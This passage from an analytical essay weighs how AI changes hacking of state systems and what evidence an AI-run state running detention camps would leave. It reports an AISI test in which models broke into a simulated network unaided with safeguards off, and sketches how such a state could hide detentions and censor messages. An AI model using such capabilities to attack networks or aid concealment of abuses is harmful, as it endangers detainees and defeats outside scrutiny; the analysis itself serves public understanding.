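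A ministry that runs these firms' software and keeps it up to date is probably harder to hack than it was a year ago. But attackers can turn to other companies' software, as independent researchers did. Mosk found that after the launch, researchers who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Many of a state's secrets are held by small suppliers such as Landasoft, which built the police tool behind the Urumqi database.

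Hacktivists are unlikely to get the best restricted models, so they have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the lag in cybersecurity was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October estimate for the research group Epoch AI, used a different measure. Suppose that a state can find a flaw with the best closed model *L* months before hacktivists can find it with an open one, and that it takes *D* months to install a fix everywhere. Hacktivists can then exploit the flaw for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is less than *L*. With a lag of six months, a ministry that takes one month to install the fix is safe, whereas a county police force that takes 18 months is exposed for a year.

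The calculation overestimates the defenders' advantage in one respect, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report that an open-weight model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. States can also lose their head start. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the best AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a supplier or its government can revoke it. China can't use Anthropic's models, but Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models and could give the state early access to them.

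*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that if AI finds flaws quickly, security depends on how fast people or machines can repair them. AI can also write fixes and rewrite old programs in newer languages that prevent many common errors in handling memory. This work became much faster and cheaper during 2026. An AI-run state might replace its old systems sooner than today's ministries can, because it would have fewer staff to retrain. But rewriting a program doesn't help if somebody leaves the server open, as with the Baidu-linked data, or if an intruder logs in with a real password.

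Attackers did well in the newest test, though the conditions were easy. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, an error in the set-up gave the newer model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. An AI-run state could have software watching its networks all the time.

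Experts disagree about how much damage widely available hacking tools will do. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep hacking abilities from malicious users. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was more sceptical, because he saw little public evidence of new harm more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone looking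 for evidence of wrongdoing also has to find the right machine and copy its files before anyone notices.

On this evidence, AI probably favours a rich central government that has its own models and repairs its software quickly, while attackers do best against neglected local offices and small suppliers. Today's bureaucracies have thousands of those, and an AI-run state might have far fewer, but it would first go through a period when its new systems were in use but not yet secure.

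### One detention programme, run in two ways

A hypothetical state holds 50,000 people without trial in ten camps. In one version, 10,000 officials, including police, guards, clerks and doctors, do the work. In the other, 50 officials supervise AI systems that control the cameras, doors and robots and choose whom to detain. The second version, like Forethought's forecast, requires much better robots than exist today.

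We also assume that each official has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the programme and a 1 per cent chance of exposing part of it by mistake, independently of the others. The table compares what outsiders might find.

| Trace | 10,000 officials | 50 officials and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Walls, towers, staff housing and car parks | Walls and fences, with little staff housing |
| Supplies | Food for everyone, uniforms, batons | Food for detainees, robots, spare parts, computing equipment |
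| Phones, cars and flights of staff | Thousands of daily journeys | A few dozen people, who can take precautions |
| Records for sale | Many clerks with access | Few sellers, or none |
| Staff mistakes | About 100 people make one | 40% chance that anyone does |
| Copies of orders | In every local office | On a few well-guarded systems |
| Leaks | Almost certain | 5% chance |
| Detainees and their families | Hundreds of thousands of people | The same |

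Evidence from buildings would survive best. Investigators could find the camps in satellite images in either version, and the 50,000 detainees would still need perhaps 50 tonnes of food a day. An analyst might even learn something from the lack of a car park, which would be unusual at a large guarded compound. But as in Xinjiang, the images wouldn't show how many people were inside or why.

Commercial data about staff would nearly vanish. In the first version, an investigator with phone location data could trace guards from the camps to their homes, but in this one only fifty people are involved, and they can leave their phones behind. The detainees' phones might still provide evidence, if thousands of them sent their last signal near the same police stations. Companies that supplied the robots and software would also have records that a hacker could steal, and Geedge's files are a precedent.

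In a state run by AI, human mistakes would still be likely even after leaks became rare. Cutting the staff from 10,000 to 50 would reduce the chance of a leak from near certainty to 1 in 20, but the chance that somebody is careless would still be 2 in 5, before counting any mistakes by the AI.

A central AI system would give hackers fewer ways in, but a successful break-in would expose more. If 100 local offices each held the orders and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 95 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a single central system with the same risk. The central system would hold the name of every detainee, the instructions for choosing them and perhaps a log of who approved each change. The state couldn't delete all this, because the programme would need most of it to run. Such a log would also make it harder for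 the 50 officials to blame the machine.

The evidence that depends least on staff comes from the detainees and their relatives. If 50,000 detainees have four close relatives each, 200,000 people know that someone is missing. But they may not be heard. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) discusses Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, which treated its own calculations as correct and left poor people to prove otherwise. The paper argues that the system kept ministers from seeing the harm to people, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. That may overrate manual bureaucracies, since staff did warn their managers, to little effect. But Australia had a free press and courts, and the victims could speak openly. An AI-run state could read every message its citizens sent and block the ones about the camps.

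A state run by AI might also not need camps. If it could watch everyone all the time, it could confine 50,000 people to their homes by cancelling their travel passes, freezing their bank accounts and sending a drone whenever one of them went out. There would be no new walls for a satellite to photograph and no lorries to count. Unless a hacker got into the system, nearly everything outsiders learned would have to come from the people confined or their neighbours.
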